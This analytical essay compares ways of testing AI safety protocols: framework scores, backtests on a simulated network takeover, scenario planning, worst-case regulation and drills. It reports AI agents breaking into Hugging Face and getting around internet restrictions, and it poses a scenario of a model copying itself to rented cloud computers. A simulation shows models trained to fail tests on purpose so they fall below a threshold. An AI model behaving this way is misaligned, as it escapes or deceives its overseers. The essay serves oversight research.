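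### Scoring what the documents promise

Scoring a protocol's text takes few resources because the scorer needs only the document. The group SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework receives between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with a higher score for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider". The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted areas. The table shows six of the twelve companies, with the median and best scores for all twelve.

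| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
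| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores are not due only to an impossibly high standard. The most worrying result is that no company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed.

Which company ranks first depends on how the areas are weighted. If the first two areas counted double, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 32% to 31%. The choice of evidence matters even more. Meta scores 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that also looks at research and other practices, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. It scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, from before the company dropped its pledge to pause.

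SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they score whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. In the invented protocol, a company that set its threshold at 45 break-ins out of 50 could earn as much credit for having a threshold as one that set it at 10.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar tool for governments. An evaluator lists all of a country's official AI rules on a given date and scores them on 25 criteria, from 1 (a search found nothing) to 5 (fully specified). Five categories count for 20% each: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic benefit. If the evaluator can't tell whether a provision exists, for instance because there is no reliable translation, they leave the item unscored instead of giving it a 1.

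Prabhakar and colleagues publish no country totals. In their only example, on legal force, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2. They add that Singapore's guidance may still describe good practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute.

The scoring gives little weight to the problem of unknown capabilities. Adapting to new technology is one of five criteria in its category, so it makes up 4% of the total. A country with no process for updating its rules would score at most 0.16 points lower on the five-point scale than a country with the best possible process.

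Nobody knows yet whether either kind of score predicts anything, either. Prabhakar and colleagues leave comparing the scores with incidents and enforcement records to later studies. OpenAI had the second-highest score of the twelve companies, but its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That doesn't refute the scores, because a company with much weaker models could avoid such an accident even with a poor framework. A fair comparison would need companies with similarly capable models, and there are only a few.

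### A backtest on the first network takeover

A backtest applies a rule to past events to see what would have happened if the rule had been in force. The first AI takeover of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) 32-step simulated network is a convenient test case because it can be dated. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, as AISI notes, and the model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

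| Rule | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Examine models above 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Covers frontier models from GPT-4 onwards | Three years early, with no specific warning |
| Run the takeover test every January and July | Nothing found in January, Mythos Preview caught in July | About three months late |
| Run it before each release, with ten attempts and 100 million tokens | Mythos Preview caught, with a probability of 97% | On time |
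| Run it before each release, with 10 million tokens | Mythos Preview passes | Never |
| Raise an alarm when a model averages 16 of the 32 steps | Claude Opus 4.6 flagged | Two months early |

The compute rule would have listed Mythos Preview with every other leading model since 2023, and nothing on the list would have pointed to hacking or April 2026.

The 97% figure is correct only if the model's true success rate was 30%. At that rate, the probability falls to 83% with five attempts and 30% with one. Three successes in ten are also compatible with a true rate as low as about 7%, and ten attempts at that rate would have produced at least one success only about half the time. Testing only before release would also have missed the improvement in the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute concluded from that improvement that large jumps in ability don't always come with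 a new model release.

The step-count alarm looks like the best rule in the table only because the number 16 was chosen after the results were known. Nobody in 2025 had a good reason to prefer 16. An alarm at 10 steps would have flagged Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and one at 20 would have given no warning before Mythos Preview itself.

No model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. A rule triggered by the first success on such an exercise could have raised an alarm even earlier, up to a year in advance. It would also have restricted several models that couldn't take over even an undefended network. A backtest on a single event doesn't count such false alarms.

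Anyone who backtests enough rules will find one that fits the past event. If ten useless rules each independently have a 20% chance of raising an alarm at about the right time, the chance that at least one does is 89%. Whoever runs the backtest also picks the event, usually a famous one, and the test that turned out to matter. A rule written in 2023 would probably have named a different hacking exercise.

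A fairer method is to publish several rules now, with their thresholds and test budgets, and apply all of them to every major model over the next two years. Researchers would then count each rule's misses, false alarms and delays, and could not adjust the rules to fit the results.

### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

A backtest covers only one history, and the next dangerous ability may arrive differently. Under deep uncertainty, experts can't agree on the probabilities of different futures, or even on which outcomes are possible. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress. The OECD assigns them no probabilities and says current evidence can't rule out any of them.

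Planners can still test a protocol against many futures. They list the uncertain facts that affect it and combine them into as many futures as they can handle. Then they look for the combinations in which the protocol fails. They choose signposts, which are observable signs that one of those futures is arriving, and prepare a response to each.

A company might test a model's abilities every six months and raise an alarm when they reach a quarter of the dangerous level. It doesn't know how fast abilities will double, how long its safeguards will take, or whether its tests reveal all of a model's ability or only half. The company can use the formula for the longest safe testing interval to check whether its safeguards would be ready in time under each set of assumptions about these unknowns.

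| Abilities double every | Full ability seen, response in 1 month | Full ability seen, response in 3 months | Half seen, response in 1 month | Half seen, response in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | In time | In time | In time | Too late |
| 4 months | In time | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 3 months | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The plan fails in eight of the twelve futures, but its chance of failing isn't necessarily two-thirds, because nobody has said how likely each future is. The company can still use the failures to see what to fix. If it tests every three months instead, only three failures remain. In all three, the tests reveal half of the system's ability, so improving the tests would then help more than running them more often.

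The table also suggests using the doubling time of abilities as a signpost. If the tests reveal everything and safeguards take three months, half-yearly testing is enough only while abilities take at least four and a half months to double. The company could therefore decide in advance to switch to quarterly tests when the measured doubling time drops below six months, and set aside the staff and computing budget for them. METR's figures for models since 2024 would already have triggered the switch.

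Mengesha and colleagues cite Dutch flood planning as an example of this approach. Flood planners can ask how much sea-level rise a barrier can withstand, which is easier to answer than when the sea will reach that level. For example, a hypothetical barrier can cope with another 50 centimetres and takes 25 years to replace. Work on the replacement must start when 12.5 centimetres of margin remain if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, or when 25 centimetres remain if it rises 10 millimetres a year. The planners can keep the cheaper barrier for now, as long as they measure the sea level and have the next design ready. AI planners have a harder problem because their margin may be a few months and they don't know where the danger begins.

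Mengesha and colleagues apply the approach to governments. In one of their scenarios, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. A government doesn't need to estimate how likely this is before asking who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to shut the model down.

They divide AI crises into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for scenarios that cover the different combinations. This makes it harder to fill the set of scenarios with whatever people currently worry about. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, and those scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had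 changed.

For each scenario, raters decide whether a government capability would be relevant, whether officials could use it in time without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects. A government can then identify capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much harm, or that are indispensable in the worst ones.

The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team rated each at most twice. The team judged that governments couldn't improvise 12 of the 13 in time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 capabilities at once. If a response needed all 12, and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the response would work only 28% of the time.

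Getting institutions to act and organising joint international action rank near the top under most ways of setting priorities. If a larger study confirms this, a government could begin with these two capabilities before settling how much risk it accepts. But the ratings are the team's own informed guesses about events that have never happened, and the method deliberately leaves out triggers. It can show which capabilities a government should have, but someone still has to choose the signposts for when to invest in them.

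### A rule for the worst case

Scenario planning depends on people thinking of the right futures. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) instead look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever a developer may learn about its technology.

In one model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. A developer decides how far to take it, can't undo what it has developed, and learns privately about the harms along the way. At any given level of confidence, the regulator would stop no later than the developer, for example because outsiders bear part of the harm. The regulator can charge the developer according to how far it takes the technology, but doesn't know what, if anything, the developer will learn or how quickly.

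The best rule is a simple one in which the developer pays a fixed fee to enter, faces no further charge as it continues, and must stop at a hard limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this rule to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision before all the usual rules apply.

The fee secures a minimum payoff for the regulator. Because there is no further charge, the developer stays responsive to bad news, and if a developer that favours more development wants to stop, the regulator wants it to stop too. The limit is needed because good news, or the absence of bad news, may make the developer confident enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop.

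Invented numbers can illustrate one of their examples. Each unit of development is worth +1 if the technology is beneficial and −1 if it is harmful. If it is harmful, society also loses 0.1 times the square of the level reached. The regulator thinks the technology is 80% likely to be beneficial, so a developer that learns nothing expects to gain 0.6 per unit and never stops. By level 100, society's expected result is 0.6 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 100², or −140.

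If p is the regulator's initial probability that the technology is beneficial, their formula puts the limit at

(2p − 1) / (0.1 × (1 − p)).

For p = 0.8, this is 30 and the entry fee is 18. Without a limit, a developer at level 50 that is 85% confident would continue, because it needs only 50% confidence, while society would need almost 92%.

Without a hard limit, the worst case is a long period without bad news, in which the developer becomes just confident enough to keep going. If the technology is harmful after all, it has gone very far by the time this becomes clear. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. In such cases, the lack of bad news is uninformative and also encourages the developer to take more risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator's losses can be unlimited even with a tax at a constant rate. A tax that rises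 steeply enough does protect the regulator, and the hard limit is an extreme version of such a tax.

The rule is robust to whatever the developer learns, but not to mistakes in the regulator's own starting belief. In the example, the limit is 5 if the regulator starts with a belief of 60%, 30 at 80% and 80 at 90%. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator that learns should move the limit only when its own beliefs change. Government testers and embedded evaluators are valuable even under a hard limit, because a regulator without its own evidence has no sound basis for raising that limit.

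AI may violate several assumptions of the model. The model assumes that the regulator can measure how far development has gone, but training compute is only a partial measure. It also includes only one developer, so it leaves out rivals in countries without a limit. Finally, it assumes that the regulator will hold firm when a company insists that its technology has proved safe, but governments and companies have often changed their thresholds under pressure.

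The worst-case standard is open to dispute. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (2019) instead minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best result possible in hindsight. For example, suppose a ban yields 0 whether a technology is safe or harmful, a limit yields 30 if it is safe and −10 if it is harmful, and no rule yields 100 if it is safe and −100 if it is harmful. The ban has the best worst case, but its largest regret is 100, from giving up a safe technology, while the limit's largest regret is only 70. A government would choose the ban if it wanted above all to avoid disaster, and the limit if it also worried about giving up a safe technology.

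### Exercises and simulations

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would have to act in a real emergency practise responding to a fictional one. To test the invented protocol, an organiser might tell the safety committee on a Friday evening that a customer has given the released model a new tool and that the model now breaks into 23 networks. One of the committee's three members is on a plane. The protocol leaves the decision to the committee but doesn't specify whether two members are enough to make it, and someone scoring the protocol from its text could easily miss that gap.

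NVIDIA's framework promises regular safety drills to stress-test its emergency plans. This helped the company get the highest of the twelve scores for risk culture, though its overall score is only 16%. A promise doesn't show how well the drills go, so outsiders would learn more if companies published the scenarios, the target times and how long people took. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions and staff were slow to stop it. An exercise the month before might have revealed how slowly they would respond, without any risk.

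According to Mengesha and colleagues, the British government's 2026 assessment of national readiness covered all 23 of its emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, included a red team to challenge the results. AI-specific exercises could use the same process, but the government would first need a set of AI scenarios.

Researchers have also begun to simulate institutions with language models in place of people. In *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), models with invented life stories acted as legislators under different rules. With a minimal charter, free debate and first-past-the-post elections, the legislators turned to threats and blackmail, and the legislature deadlocked. With a fuller charter and an AI mediator that steered debates back to shared principles, conflicts eased. The charter and the debating procedure both differed between these two runs, so comparing them doesn't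 show which one helped. The simulated legislators' behaviour is also weak evidence about real politicians, and the study doesn't test rules for AI.

In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), language models play a regulator, a developer and a user, and each chooses between two strategies after reading the payoffs for every combination of choices. Such a game can show whether a model playing the developer breaks a rule when doing so raises its payoff. It can't reveal a strategy that the designers left out, and real companies often respond to rules in ways nobody listed.

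According to *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), none of the major AI governance frameworks includes a systematic simulation of its own effects, such as how firms will reorganise to avoid the high-risk category. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that such responses are normal and that compliance can rise while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz recommends using simulation to find unintended consequences, not to make predictions.

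Even a very small simulation can find a loophole. In this one, ten companies have models that can break into 18, 19, 20 and so on up to 27 of the test networks, and any company whose model breaks into 20 or more must add safeguards. If everyone is honest, eight companies must do so. But suppose each company can train its model to fail on up to three of the test networks without making it any less dangerous elsewhere, and does this whenever it would bring the score below 20. The models that would have scored 20, 21 and 22 now fall below the threshold, so only five companies add safeguards, though all ten appear to comply. A regulator that saw this in advance could keep some of the networks secret.

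### Which method can prove a protocol wrong

The table ranks the methods by how directly each can show that a protocol would fail.

| Method | Claim it can refute | Data that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Drills, and trials on a model known to be dangerous | "Our people and controls will stop this in time" | Published scenarios, target times and actual times |
| Backtests | "This threshold would have caught past dangers" | Dated test results with budgets and numbers of attempts |
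| Searches across many futures | "This schedule is safe however fast AI improves" | Response times and estimates of the elicitation gap |
| Worst-case models | "This type of rule limits the damage whatever the developer learns" | Evidence on how harm grows with capability |
| Simulations of companies and officials | "Nobody will find it worthwhile to get around this rule" | Records of how companies reacted to earlier rules |
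| Scores | "The text covers this" | Later incidents at companies with similar models |
| A quiet record | Almost nothing | A count of dangerous models that the protocol actually faced |

Drills rank first because they test whether real people and real controls respond in time. They cover only the emergencies the organisers thought of, so planners should use the search across futures to choose what to rehearse. Backtests also use real results, but only from the past. The next three methods depend on a model of the world, and a failure in the model may not occur in reality. Scores rank near the bottom because a protocol can contain every recommended clause and still have the wrong threshold.

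Near misses would be especially useful data. Companies know how often a monitor raised an alarm, how often the alarm was false, how long people took to respond, and which dangerous behaviour testers found only after a model had passed. If a company published this information every quarter for all its models, outsiders could estimate its rates of misses and false alarms without waiting for a disaster. It would also have to report the quarters without alarms and how much testing it did in them, because a company that hardly tests will have few alarms.
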